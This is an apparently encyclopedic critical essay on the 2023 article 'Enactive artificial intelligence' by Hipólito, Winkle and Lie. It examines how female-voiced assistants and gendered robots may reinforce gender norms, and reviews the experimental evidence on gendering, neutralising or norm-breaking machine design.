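# Enactive artificial intelligence and gender norms: the argument of Inês Hipólito, Katie Winkle and Merete Lie

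## The article, its authors and the problem of female-voiced assistants

Voice assistants are programs that answer spoken questions and carry out spoken commands. Apple released Siri in 2011, and by 2016 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had released Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant. All four companies launched their assistants with a female-sounding default voice, and for years they scripted mild, joking or even grateful replies to users who insulted the assistant in sexual terms. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (June 2023), the philosopher Inês Hipólito, the roboticist Katie Winkle and the gender researcher Merete Lie treated these assistants as one case of a wider problem. They argued that designers build their culture's ideas about men and women into machines, that the machines then help those ideas persist, and that designers should challenge the ideas instead. They call an approach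 to AI design that starts from this view "enactive artificial intelligence".

In 2017, the journalist Leah Fessler insulted and propositioned the four assistants and recorded their scripted replies for the news site Quartz. Researchers at Brookings repeated the exercise in July 2020 in *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*. The replies to "You're a bitch" had changed as follows.

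| Assistant | 2017 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could", among others | "I won't respond to that" |
| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" |
| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | a dismissive noise |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" |

The assistants' voices changed less than their scripted replies. In 2020 Siri offered both male and female voices in 34 of its 41 language settings but defaulted to the female one in about 27 of them, including US English. Cortana had gained a male voice but still defaulted to a female one. Only Google had begun to assign its default voices, which it named after colors, at random. Still, when the Brookings researchers asked the four assistants whether they were women, men or non-binary, none claimed a gender.

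### UNESCO's report

Siri's "blush" reply became the title of a United Nations report, *I'd Blush if I Could* (West, Kraut and Ei Chew, 2019). UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published it in May 2019 with the German government and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance that promotes technical skills among women and girls. According to the report, Apple had already replaced the line, and from April 2019 Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". The coalition considered the new reply flatter but no less submissive.

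One of the report's three parts deals with voice assistants, and the other two deal with education. Drawing on the parts about education, UNESCO argues that female names and submissive personalities are so common in assistants because hardly any women work in the teams that build them. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* gives the figures behind this claim: women make up 12 percent of AI researchers and 6 percent of software developers.

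The Independent's *Amazon Alexa and Siri accused of sexism* quoted the charge that the assistants themselves make women seem "subservient and tolerant of poor treatment". Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director for gender equality, spoke of "obedient and obliging machines that pretend to be women". She said their servility influences how people talk to female voices and gives women a model of how to respond to requests.

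UNESCO advised companies and governments to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage gendered insults. It also wanted more women and girls to gain advanced technical skills, so that they could direct the technology alongside men. SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality* reported that UNESCO further recommended exploring whether a voice assistant could have a neutral "machine gender".

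UNESCO's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The four companies rewrote their assistants' replies between 2017 and 2020, while their technical staff remained mostly male. At Google, the share of women in technical roles rose only from 16.6 percent in 2014 to 23.6 percent in 2020, according to figures collected by Brookings. So a company can change an assistant's replies without first changing its workforce, at least when it faces criticism from journalists and UN agencies. According to the report, countries that score higher on gender equality also tend to have fewer women in advanced technology degrees. Women are 6 percent of graduates in information and communication technology in Belgium and 58 percent in the United Arab Emirates, according to the GCED Clearinghouse, an education archive. General progress toward equality may therefore not be enough to change the workforce.

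Corat's claim about effects is harder to establish. In the 1990s the Stanford researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people apply gender stereotypes to male-sounding and female-sounding computer voices. Corat's worry is that the machines in turn affect how people treat women, which requires separate evidence. Hipólito, Winkle and Lie need such evidence too, because much of their case for changing the machines rests on the machines' influence on people.

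### The article and its authors

*Enactive artificial intelligence* is eleven pages long and came out on 8 June 2023 in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*, a journal covering the overlap between neuroscience, robotics and AI. Hipólito and colleagues recruited no participants, ran no experiment and described no systematic search of the literature, but the journal labelled the article "Original Research" and its abstract misleadingly has the headings of a laboratory report ("Introduction", "Methods", "Results" and "Discussion"). Under "Methods", the abstract mentions a "multidisciplinary framework". Its "Results" are four principles for ethical AI (explainability, fairness, transparency and auditability), which the body of the article introduces without deriving them from any data.

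The article makes a conceptual argument, reviews existing robot experiments and offers two lists of guidelines, one for AI in general and one for robots. It differs from the other four papers in its collection, which Staffa, Tolu and Kang (2023) introduced in *Women in neurorobotics*. Three of them report measurements of muscle or brain signals, and the fourth reviews neuroscience research on empathy toward robots.

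According to the article's contribution statement, Inês Hipólito conceived the overall argument and drafted the introduction, the section on enactivism and the closing section with the guidelines. Hipólito is a lecturer in the philosophy of AI at Macquarie University in Sydney, and also had a post at Humboldt University in Berlin when the article was published. In *Why diversity and inclusion needs to be at the forefront* (Hipólito and Pirchner, 2023), an interview from soon after the article appeared, Hipólito called the idea of the mind as a computer a common misconception that hides both the complexity of human experience and the biases in AI design. The criticism has since become more technical. In *The Eigenvector Trap*, prepared for a talk in September 2025, Hipólito (2025) described current AI systems as prediction machines that gain accuracy but lose adaptability, and argued that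 more data and larger models do not solve this problem.

Katie Winkle, who drafted the section on robots, trained as a mechanical engineer in Bristol, took a doctorate in robotics in 2020 and worked at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden before becoming an assistant professor at Uppsala University. *Feminist Human-Robot Interaction*, by Winkle and colleagues, won the best-paper award for theory and methods at the 2023 ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction. The robot section contains nearly all of the joint article's experimental evidence, an important part of which comes from Winkle's own studies of a robot that answers back to sexist abuse.

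Merete Lie, a professor emerita at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, wrote the section on feminist technoscience. Lie's research ranges from household technology to egg donation. In 1996, Lie and Knut Holtan Sørensen published *Making Technology Our Own?*, a book about how people "domesticate" technology by fitting it into their lives in ways its designers may not have planned. Kilden's *Intelligent robots may strengthen gender norms* refers to a 2003 interview in which Lie said that the gender of an object is found in its context and in how people perceive it.

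The three contributions do not always agree. For instance, Hipólito's guidelines for robots begin by calling for gender-neutral designs, but Winkle's section gives reasons to doubt that designers can easily achieve them.

### The male gaze

Hipólito and colleagues connect female-voiced assistants with the "male gaze" in their introduction. The film theorist Laura Mulvey introduced the term in the 1970s to describe how Hollywood films put the viewer in a man's place. Male characters act, the camera and the audience look along with them, and the women on screen are there to be looked at. Hipólito and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the tendency of art, literature and media to show the world from a masculine perspective and to present women as subservient objects instead of people with agency.

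Hipólito, Winkle and Lie see the male gaze in AI wherever mostly male teams design for men's needs, and above all in products with a feminine form that are meant to please or serve. Their main examples are sex robots and the assistants Siri and Alexa, for which they borrow the phrase "the smart wife" from a book by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy. They argue that machines made in the image of a desirable and obedient woman reflect the hierarchies of the society that produces them.

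The concept of the male gaze suits some of these cases better than others. A sex robot is an object for looking at and using, so Mulvey's analysis applies with little change. Siri has no body to look at. People object to its obedience, which a theory of domestic service or secretarial work might explain at least as well. The concept fits least well where the article extends it to biased algorithms and datasets in general. Brookings cites a test in which common speech recognition systems were 16 percentage points less accurate for Black speakers than for white ones. That bias is serious, but it does not involve presenting women as objects.

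The introduction also lists women who contributed to computing and robotics, including Ada Lovelace and the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. However, it wrongly credits the Unimate, the first industrial robot, to a "Hiroko Kitamura". George Devol invented it, as The Henry Ford's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961* records.

### Feminist technoscience and enactivism

Feminist technoscience is the study of how gender and other social relations shape science and technology, and how science and technology shape them. *Gender and Technology*, a historical survey, dates the field to the 1980s and to scholars such as Sandra Harding, Donna Haraway and Evelyn Fox Keller. It began as a challenge to the belief that science has no culture, a belief the anthropologist Sharon Traweek found among the physicists she studied. Harding argued that the people who make science also influence its content.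 This claim is more controversial than the view, which many people accept, that too few women work in science and that universities should recruit more of them. Lie's section gives the example of Emily Martin's 1991 study, which found that medical textbooks described egg and sperm cells as behaving in stereotypically feminine and masculine ways.

The same reasoning applies to everyday objects. Lie took part in two exhibitions called *The Gender of Things*, in Norway and the Netherlands, which displayed watches, bicycles and kitchenware. Designers of such things guess at the interests and skills of future users, and the finished product then seems to confirm that men and women differ in those ways. But users can interpret a product differently from its designer, and Lie thinks this leaves room for new technology to widen women's opportunities. Her position is more hopeful than the article's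 introduction, which describes technology as mostly reproducing existing hierarchies.

The article takes from Black feminist thought the idea of intersectionality, which holds that gender, race, class and other social positions combine, so that nobody can understand a person's disadvantage by looking at one of them at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit that Black women had brought against General Motors. The court would not let them combine race and sex in a single claim, and it rejected their claim of sex discrimination because the company had hired women, although those women were white. Under an intersectional approach, a robot's designer should ask what role the machine has, which users have little power in the situation, and what people expect of someone in its position, as well as whether it looks or sounds female.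 The experiments that the article describes are much narrower, mostly varying a robot's gender and leaving race and class aside.

The word "enactive" comes from cognitive science. Enactivists hold that cognition is an organism's embodied interaction with its environment, whereas on the standard computational picture the mind takes in information, builds an inner representation of the world and works out what to do. In a common illustration, a fielder can catch a ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that the ball moves steadily in view. The catch depends on a continuing loop between eye, legs and ball. Radical enactivism, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin set out in books of 2013 and 2017, also denies that basic cognition, such as perceiving or reaching, has representational content, meaning anything that could be true or false of the world. On this view, content arises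 only when people take part in shared cultural practices, above all language. Hipólito and colleagues add the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a concept lies in its use. They conclude that "woman" has no fixed meaning independent of what a community does with the word, and that people, including engineers, acquire its meaning through enculturation, the process by which they take on their community's habits and values.

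## The argument that AI design is a cultural practice

Hipólito, Winkle and Lie base their argument about machines on this claim about meaning. They do not number its steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A community fixes the meaning of a concept by using it. This holds for "woman" as it does for "nature", and the meaning shifts as the community's practices shift.
2. People pick up these meanings through enculturation, which affects everything from bodily habits that need no thought to logic and mathematics.
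3. The people who design AI grew up in some community like everyone else. Its practices influence which problems they consider worth solving and how they turn values into design choices, so their products carry their standpoint.
4. The products enter daily life. As people deal with them, the machines help to form those people's identities and the norms they live by.

Hipólito, Winkle and Lie conclude that designing AI is a cultural practice, which draws on a culture and feeds back into it. Judging a machine therefore requires asking who made it, what problem they wanted it to solve, and where people use it. The four steps alone do not establish that designers should also challenge gender norms, because that conclusion needs the further premise that the present norms are bad.

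The argument depends mainly on the claim about designers, which the article supports too quickly. Hipólito and colleagues appeal to "the theory-ladenness of value-laden science", a phrase that conflates two ideas. Observation is theory-laden if what scientists see depends partly on the theories they already hold, as when a radiologist sees a tumor where a layperson sees a gray smudge. Science is value-laden if moral and political values influence what scientists study and how they weigh the evidence. An engineer's observations can depend on theory without depending on any view about women. Hipólito and colleagues therefore need to show case by case that values influence design, because gender norms are easy to find in the scripts of the four voice assistants but much harder to find in the code that keeps a robot arm steady.

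Profit is a rival explanation for submissive assistants. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, cites Haraldsen's argument that companies design many digital systems to advance their own interests, often against those of their users. An engineer who disliked submissive assistants might still have had to build one because the employer expected it to sell. If so, recruiting engineers with a different standpoint would change less than the article suggests.

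Sociologists of technology had argued for decades, without any theory of basic cognition, that designers shape machines, which in turn shape society. Radical enactivism can add an account of how norms take hold. If much of what people learn from their culture consists of habits rather than beliefs, a user can get used to barking orders at a female voice without coming to believe that women should obey. An engineer with egalitarian opinions can likewise choose a female voice because it sounds right. These are psychological claims that need evidence, and asking people about their beliefs may not be the best way to get it.

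### Co-production and the freedom of users

Researchers in feminist technoscience call this two-way influence the "co-production" of gender and technology. In her section of the article, Lie adopts the idea but also reports an objection from Karen Barad, a philosopher trained in physics, that the term suggests gender and technology were separate to begin with. Barad prefers "intra-action", on the view that things become distinct only through their entanglement with one another.

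The first preprint of the article, from January 2023, illustrated this with Barad's example of ultrasound. On Barad's account, the equipment, the clinic's routines and the image together help to make the fetus a separate patient, rather than just showing one that was already there. The published version omits this example and mentions only transplants and new medications as cases where technology has entered human biology.

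Intra-action fits badly with the rest of the article. Lie's own work on how people domesticate technology separates the user from the device, and Lie concedes that people still encounter new technology as something "out there". Winkle's experiments vary what a robot says and measure what viewers think of it, which makes sense only if the researchers can distinguish the robot from the viewers. The article would lose little by dropping Barad, because co-production is enough to support its conclusion.

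Lie points out that users reinterpret devices. If they partly decide for themselves what a machine means, a meek assistant may not teach anybody that women are meek. A defiant robot may not teach anybody the opposite either, since a user can take its defiance as a joke or a malfunction. Experiments are needed to find out what users learn from these machines, because the four steps cannot settle it.

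### The three conditions and why they fail

In the preprint of 17 January 2023, subtitled "Overcoming Male Gaze", Hipólito and colleagues tried to define an enactive AI robot. They said such a robot had to shape individual and social identity, do so through human-robot interaction, and interact bodily. The abstract and the conclusion joined these conditions with "and", but the section on enactive AI twice joined them with "or". Four examples show that the difference is large.

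| Machine | Shapes identity? | Through human-robot interaction? | Interacts bodily? | Qualifies under "and"? | Qualifies under "or"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking robot head | Plausibly | Yes | Partly: it has a face but no limbs | Borderline | Yes |
| Voice-only assistant | Plausibly | Only if a loudspeaker counts as a robot | No | No | Yes |
| Hiring algorithm | Plausibly, by affecting who gets which job | No | No | No | Yes |
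| Obedient "smart wife" robot | Plausibly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If "and" joins the three conditions, the definition excludes Siri and Alexa, the article's main examples of gendered AI outside sex robots, and possibly the Furhat, the talking head in Winkle's experiments. If "or" joins them, it includes a hiring algorithm that applicants never see. "And" is probably the intended reading, because the preprint also remarked that existing embodied robotics meets only the bodily condition, which is a criticism only if a robot has to meet all three.

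The "smart wife" robot is a more serious problem, since it qualifies on either reading. According to the article, a machine in the form of a pleasing and obedient woman shapes identity by confirming its owner's belief that women are there to serve. So the conditions cover how a machine influences people but not whether the influence is good. One could defend them as a way to identify the machines whose gender matters most, and the "smart wife" would then qualify because it is the machine to worry about. But the preprint presented enactive AI as the inclusive alternative to such machines, so its definition should have excluded them.

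Hipólito and colleagues submitted the article on 21 January, and the journal accepted it on 8 May. A revised preprint, dated 7 May, had the new subtitle "Subverting Gender Norms in Robot-Human Interaction" and omitted the conditions, which the authors probably removed during peer review. A trace of them remains in the published article, which at one point describes enactive AI as "a tool that shapes individual and social individualities". Elsewhere the article calls enactive AI an approach to design, which is clearer because an approach can be inclusive even though many of the machines it studies are not.

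The later versions replace the conditions with a distinction between weak and strong embodiment. On the weak view, the body is a tool that the mind uses to gather and process information. On the strong view, the body is part of cognition, and bodily experience is the basis of how people understand the world. In a footnote to the May preprint, Hipólito and colleagues associate the weak view with motor control theory, machine learning and predictive processing (theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input). They want roboticists to adopt the strong view.

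This distinction does not identify inclusive machines either. If it applies to robots, probably no existing robot is strongly embodied, because none has bodily experience. If it applies to people who use robots, it rules out no machine, since every user has a body. The article makes more sense if the distinction is about people. A robot's face and voice matter because people respond to them with bodily habits, such as smiling, stepping back or raising their voices.

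Hipólito and colleagues also take from Simone de Beauvoir the idea that a body is both an object in the world and the means by which someone acts in it. They criticize AI design for reducing people to bodies as objects, and a machine modeled on a woman to be looked at and commanded does this. However, their five guidelines for AI in general recommend such things as diverse data and regular audits but do not mention bodies, so a designer could follow all of them and still hold the weak view.

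### Why should one set of gender norms be better than another?

Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the wider web up to December 2026 found no published response to the article. The main objections to it come instead from older disputes about relativism, gender and enactivism.

Hipólito and colleagues write that meanings are relative to the dynamics of a given community, not objective. Suppose, then, that a community uses "woman" to mean, in part, someone who serves others. If its use fixes the meaning, the community has made no mistake, and it is unclear what entitles a designer to subvert its norms. The article's closing advice that designers make AI align with "societal values" makes this problem worse, because a society with sexist values would then get sexist machines.

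The article's best resource here is standpoint theory, which it mentions in a single sentence. Sandra Harding, one of the theory's main defenders, argued that research should start from the lives of people low in a hierarchy, because they often notice what those above them have no need to notice. A receptionist who puts up with sexual remarks all day might well have seen what was wrong with "I'd blush if I could" sooner than a mostly male team of engineers. The philosopher Helen Longino, whom the article cites for this idea, holds a different view. For Longino, objectivity belongs to communities and not to individuals. A community is more objective the more it exposes its assumptions to criticism from people who do not share them, and no single position has to see best. (Another of the article's references on this point is to a review of a book about the women's health movement. The authors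 may have meant Heather Douglas, whose book on values in science came out in the same year.)

Both theories give designers a reason to listen to more kinds of people, because a diverse team can find out more, for instance that a scripted reply humiliates women. Showing that humiliating women is wrong also takes a moral premise, such as that nobody should have a lower status because of their sex. The article could state this premise. It could also point out that people in the countries where these assistants first appeared already disagree among themselves about what women should be and do. Many of them accept equality as a principle, so a critic can hold a company to values its customers already have. But this works only where enough people support equality.

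Hipólito, Winkle and Lie would have a more defensible position if they gave up the stronger claim about relativity, that every community's norms are correct by that community's own standards. Their argument depends on gender norms being human products that people can change, not on that claim.

### How much of gender is practice?

The article is inconsistent about biology. In the main text, Hipólito and colleagues say that biology does not "solely" determine gender and that embodied gender involves biology. In a footnote in the May preprint, they go further and say that social and cultural norms, not biology, determine gender. Many people would accept the claim in the main text but not the stronger one.

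The article cites Holly Lawford-Smith's *Gender-Critical Feminism* (2022) among its sources for the claim that gender extends to social and cultural phenomena. Lawford-Smith thinks that gender norms are social, but holds that women are people of the female sex, whatever norms a community imposes on them. On that view, those norms can change without changing what "woman" means. Hipólito and colleagues say that the word's meaning depends on use, and they do not discuss this disagreement about who counts as a woman.

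The article's case about robots would be no weaker if human gender owed a good deal to biology. A robot has no chromosomes, hormones or childhood. Any gender it has comes from the cues that designers give it and from how people interpret them. According to Winkle's section, nothing inherent in a machine supports attributing a gender to it. On most views of sex and gender, the norms at stake, such as who should serve and who has to put up with insults, can also change.

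However, biology limits what designers can do with the cues. Men's voices are lower on average because the larynx grows more in boys at puberty. As long as that is so, a low voice will still suggest a man to most listeners, even if a community gives up every stereotype about how men behave. Designers can more easily change what a female-sounding robot does than stop people from hearing it as female.

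### Can a machine be enactive?

Many enactivists think cognition depends on having something at stake. A bacterium has to keep producing and repairing itself or it dies, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. A robot loses nothing in this sense when someone switches it off. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a range of positions on what this means for machines. The strictest enactivists tie autonomy to metabolism, so they tend to deny that any current artificial system is autonomous. "Soft" accounts allow for artificial kinds of self-maintenance that do not copy biology.

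In their 2009 paper "Enactive artificial intelligence", Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke asked what it would take to build a machine with goals of its own. They answered that it would have to generate its own identity as a system and regulate its behavior to remain viable, which no voice assistant comes close to doing. Hipólito, Winkle and Lie used the same name 14 years later for an approach to gender-inclusive design. They cite an earlier paper by Ziemke but not the 2009 paper.

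They can reply that "enactive" describes the people in their argument, not the machines. Designers enact their culture's values when they design, and users do so when they respond. Neither claim requires a robot to care whether it survives. I think this is a good answer, but it makes the name confusing. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence: A Decision-Centric Architecture for Complex Systems* (2026) has since added to the confusion by using the label in a third sense, for a framework that helps AI systems forecast, decide and act in complex systems.

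Language models have made the dispute about machines more urgent. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that people who make inflated claims about these models assume that a language is a complete thing a model can capture, and that data can contain all of it. On their enactive view, no such complete thing exists. The education researcher Stephen Downes summarizes their view of cognition as resting on embodiment, participation and precariousness, the risk of failure that every living thing faces. Downes objects that nobody he knows of thinks the models or their data are complete. He may be right, but his objection does not address the point about precariousness. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, also oppose crediting language models with understanding.

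The best case against the skeptics comes from within enactivism, in Froese's later paper *Sense-Making Reconsidered*. Froese starts from the fact that language models now have a competence that enactivists long considered impossible without a living being's perspective. Either the models make sense of the world without a biological body, or such competence does not require making sense of the world at all. The second option is awkward for enactivists, who hold that human thinking and lived experience are inseparable, so Froese accepts the first and treats the models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. If Froese is right, Hipólito and colleagues would need to add to their argument, because a machine could then take part in a cultural practice as well as carry its designers' standpoint.

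Noller's middle position better suits the argument of Hipólito, Winkle and Lie as it stands. Noller calls language models "linguistic enactors", which take part in human conversation but have no body and no purposes of their own. They influence what people intend and do, somewhat as buildings and public institutions do. A courthouse can make visitors lower their voices although it has no intentions, and a voice assistant could help to form gender norms in the same way.

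### Hipólito's commentary on Schneider and later statements

*The Human Roots of Artificial Intelligence* (Hipólito, 2024) is the fuller source of the claim that designers put their culture's values into AI. It is a commentary on *Artificial You*, Susan Schneider's 2019 book about how advanced AI might change people's sense of self. Hipólito rejects "realism about AI", the commentary's term for the idea that AI systems exist independently of human invention, as if people had discovered them. Hipólito warns that designers who think of AI as independent and neutral can avoid responsibility for its biases. The commentary appeared in print a year after the joint article, but the article already cites it, so it belongs to the same stage of Hipólito's thinking.

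Few people believe that anyone discovered AI ready-made, so realism in this sense is easy to reject. The commentary also treats AI's human origin too readily as a reason to doubt its autonomy. Parents and teachers shape children, who still grow up to act on their own. Who made an AI system doesn't settle whether it can act in ways its makers did not intend, and its makers may be responsible in either case.

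The commentary is more useful where it draws on Beauvoir's *The Ethics of Ambiguity*. If culture forms designers as thoroughly as the four steps imply, it is hard to see how they could stand back and challenge it. Beauvoir answers that people are always in a situation they did not choose but remain free to act within it. Designers can then be products of their culture and still be responsible for what they pass on. The joint article cites Beauvoir on the ambiguity of the body, but her argument about freedom would have served it better.

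Since then Hipólito has written and spoken more about minds and machines than about gender. According to the notes for *Is anything objective?*, an undated episode of the podcast Love & Philosophy, Hipólito calls for culturally sensitive and inclusive AI and criticizes the idea that language models have human-like consciousness. The notes also list a discussion of rethinking AI through active inference, the theory that organisms act to make their predictions and sensations match. Active inference is closely related to predictive processing, which the 2023 footnote placed on the weak side of the distinction about embodiment.

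*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports another three-condition framework by Hipólito and others, for minimal sentience. A system must actively maintain itself, adapt based on its history, and act autonomously. These conditions are much closer to those Froese and Ziemke set in 2009 than to the 2023 preprint's conditions, which mostly concerned a machine's effects on people. An obedient "smart wife" robot meets the 2023 conditions but would fail these, because it neither maintains itself nor acts autonomously.

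## Should a robot or voice assistant have a gender?

Designers who accept that machines help to form gender norms still have to decide how a machine should look and sound. They can give it the gender that users expect for its job, try to give it no gender, or give it recognisable gender cues and have it act against the stereotype. Hipólito, Winkle and Lie support removing gender in one passage and breaking the norm in another, but never choose between the two.

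### Matching what users expect

A robot is useful only if people are willing to interact with it, and familiar cues help them guess what it is for and how it will behave. Designers who favor matching can also argue that people bring their stereotypes to the machine anyway.

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) showed that a voice alone can set off these stereotypes. They had 40 people use talking computers that gave no hint of gender except the voice. The participants applied all three stereotypes that the researchers tested, including the belief that men know more about computers and women more about love and relationships. The researchers had not misled anyone about where the voices came from.

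In 2012 Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel of the University of Bielefeld found something similar with faces. They showed 60 students pictures of two robot heads and asked how well 24 traits fitted each. According to the abstract, reprinted in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012), participants saw the short-haired robot as more "agentic" (assertive, dominant) and the long-haired one as more "communal" (warm, caring). They also thought the short-haired robot better suited to transporting goods and monitoring devices, and less suited to preparing meals and caring for elderly people. Hair length may not explain all of this, though researchers often cite the result as an effect of hair length. The long-haired head also had slightly curved lips, while the other had straight ones, according to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*.

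Both experiments show that people stereotype machines, but not that people accept a machine more readily when it fits the stereotype. The evidence for that is weaker. Bryant, Borenstein and Howard (2020) gave the humanoid robot Pepper a male or a female name and voice and asked people about jobs such as firefighter, security guard, nanny and home health aide. The robot's gender made no difference to how competent people thought it was or how far they trusted it to do the job.

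Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, got much the same result for hospital work. They showed 89 people a picture of Pepper as "Alexander", with a blue tie, or "Alexandra", with a pink scarf. The robot either analysed medical data or gave patients emotional support. People trusted its abilities more when it analysed data, whichever name it had. With only about 22 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of gender. The tie also failed to make Pepper seem male, since people in a pretest rated Alexander as slightly more female than male.

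The broadest evidence comes from *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of 35 papers with 3,902 participants. The robot's gender on its own affected 22 of the 132 outcome measures, but none of the 36 measures of competence, likability, credibility or acceptance. Where it had an effect, people mostly followed stereotypes, for instance by rating female robots as warmer. Perugia and Lisy concluded that gender cues seem to do more harm than good. Small benefits remain possible, because 13 of the 35 studies did not check whether participants saw the robot's gender as the researchers intended.

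Service work may be an exception. Perugia and Lisy added five newer papers to their review, and in the three about service robots, customers seemed to prefer female robots or robots of their own gender. In one of these, a female robot left customers more satisfied than a male one did.

More recent experiments give matching only limited support. Grassini and Guidi (2026) showed 314 people an AI-generated picture of a masculine or a feminine robot. On a seven-point scale, people rated the masculine robot as more suitable for tasks such as repairing a bike or guarding a home (4.78 against 4.29). For childcare, therapy and other stereotypically feminine tasks, both robots scored 4.06. People did not trust or accept either robot more than the other. Jones and Zellou, in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, adapted the 1997 experiment, using a tutoring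 app and commercial synthetic voices. The voice's accent affected people's responses, but its gender did not. The result may differ from the 1997 one because people have become used to talking machines, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Removing gender

The roboticist Alan Winfield made the moral case for genderless machines in Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2016). Winfield had helped draft a set of ethical principles for robotics, one of which says that designers should not deceive vulnerable users and should make it obvious that a robot is a machine. In Winfield's view, a robot cannot have a gender in any meaningful sense, so a designer who gives it one can only be trying to deceive people. The drafters had children, the elderly and disabled people in mind, but Winfield argued that everyone is vulnerable where gender is concerned, because people react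 to gender cues whether they like it or not. Winfield also feared that sexualised robots would deepen the objectification of real women.

The 1997 experiment weakens Winfield's charge of deception, because its participants knew they were using computers and still stereotyped them. A gendered voice can therefore influence people without giving them a false belief, so telling them that the machine has no gender may not help much. The experiment strengthens Winfield's argument, however, if the objection is to influence rather than deception.

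Removing gender may also protect a machine from some abuse. *How Can I Help You?* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023) cites a study by Brahnam and De Angeli of conversations with chatbots. Sexual attention and negative stereotypes took up 18 percent of the conversation with female chatbots, 10 percent with male ones and 2 percent with genderless ones.

Designing a genderless assistant is difficult in practice because people supply a gender when the designer leaves it out. The best-known attempt to prevent this is Q, a synthetic voice that a group including the organisers of Copenhagen Pride released in 2019 as "genderless". Its makers placed its pitch between 145 and 175 hertz. Listeners typically hear a voice at about 110 hertz as male and one at about 210 hertz as female. But *Alexa, Google, Siri*, a paper about assistants and pronouns, cites research in which listeners still sorted ambiguous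 voices into male and female. Conversely, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) report in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* that some people hear a female-voiced assistant as neutral or as something else.

A body makes it harder for a robot to seem gender-neutral. In *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022), Perugia, Guidi, Bicchi and colleagues asked people to rate how masculine, feminine and gender-neutral 251 robots with human features looked in pictures.

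| How people saw the robot | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 115 | 46% |
| Masculine | 98 | 39% |
| Feminine | 38 | 15% |
| Ambiguous (both masculine and feminine) | 0 | 0% |

Participants rated nearly half of the robots neutral, but neutrality fell sharply as robots looked more human. A designer can make a robot neutral by making it look like a machine, but will struggle to do so if it has a face. Legs and torsos led people to see a robot as masculine, and eyelashes and clothes led them to see it as feminine, so leaving off the feminine details may produce a masculine robot rather than a neutral one. The lack of ambiguous robots is harder to interpret. Designers may never have built any, or participants may have been unwilling to give one robot both kinds of rating.

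People can also assign a gender to a chatbot based on its job, even when it has no voice, face or name. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry described nine customer service situations to 102 French speakers and asked what gender a text chatbot should have in each, from 1 (male) to 5 (female). The average was 2.67 in stereotypically male situations and 3.42 in stereotypically female ones. The gap was wider among people who scored higher on hostile sexism, meaning open antipathy toward women. The participants answered from a customer's point of view, so they may have been reporting what they thought others would want.

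A company that makes its machines gender-neutral may also lose some of its customers' affection. Reese (2023), in *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?*, reported a study in which people felt less attached to gender-neutral technology. Participants gave their reactions to a self-driving car named "Miuu".

### Keeping the cues and breaking the norm

Popular social robots such as Pepper, NAO and Furhat have human features, so people will probably go on seeing them as male or female. Bryant and colleagues' results suggest that designers gain little by matching a robot's gender to its job. In her section of the article, Winkle therefore asks why designers should not use gender cues to challenge stereotypes. A female robot could then speak with authority about engineering, or refuse to put up with an insult.

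Apart from Winkle's own experiments, the section's main evidence that a robot can go against gender stereotypes without putting users off is a 2017 study by Natalia Reich-Stiebert and Friederike Eyssel. A robot instructor with a male or female name and voice guided people through tasks from a stereotypically male or female academic field. Participants were more willing to learn with the robot in future if its gender did not match the field's stereotype. This result is based on what people said they would do, and it does not show that they learned more. Perugia and Lisy also describe a study in which a male or female robot taught participants to build a website. The researchers hoped that the female robot would be a role model for women in computer science, but found no evidence that it was.

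Grassini and Guidi described some of their robots as gentle and helpful and others as decisive and self-confident. People saw a robot as less human-like when its description went against the stereotype for its apparent gender. This is a drawback for a company that wants its robot to seem like a person, but an advantage for anyone who shares Winfield's worry about deception.

Designers who want to break norms must also choose which norms to break. Winkle tells designers to ask what people expect of the robot, which expectations to promote or challenge, and how to avoid harming users who have little power in the situation. These questions do not always lead to a defiant female robot. Winkle has since said that most people imagine such a robot when they hear "feminist robotics", and that the field should be much more than that.

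### A voice assistant for home care

A voice assistant for an 84-year-old man who lives alone might remind him to take his tablets, ask whether he has eaten, and call a nurse if he falls.

A designer who wants to match expectations would probably give a home-care robot a warm female voice and a woman's name. The man it cares for might find this familiar, but it would also reinforce the stereotype of women as tireless, uncomplaining carers. Home care also requires authority, which people stereotypically associate with men. In a 2006 experiment by Powers and Kiesler, which Perugia and Lisy summarise, 91 percent of participants were willing to follow the advice of an adult-sounding male robot, but only 50 percent would follow that of an adult-sounding female one. If the man ignores a reminder because it comes in a woman's voice, matching his expectations has made the robot less useful to him.

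To remove gender, the designer would use a voice like Q's and a name such as "Homecare". The man may still think of it as "she", because he expects women to do this kind of work. He may also feel less attached to it, which matters if he is free to unplug it.

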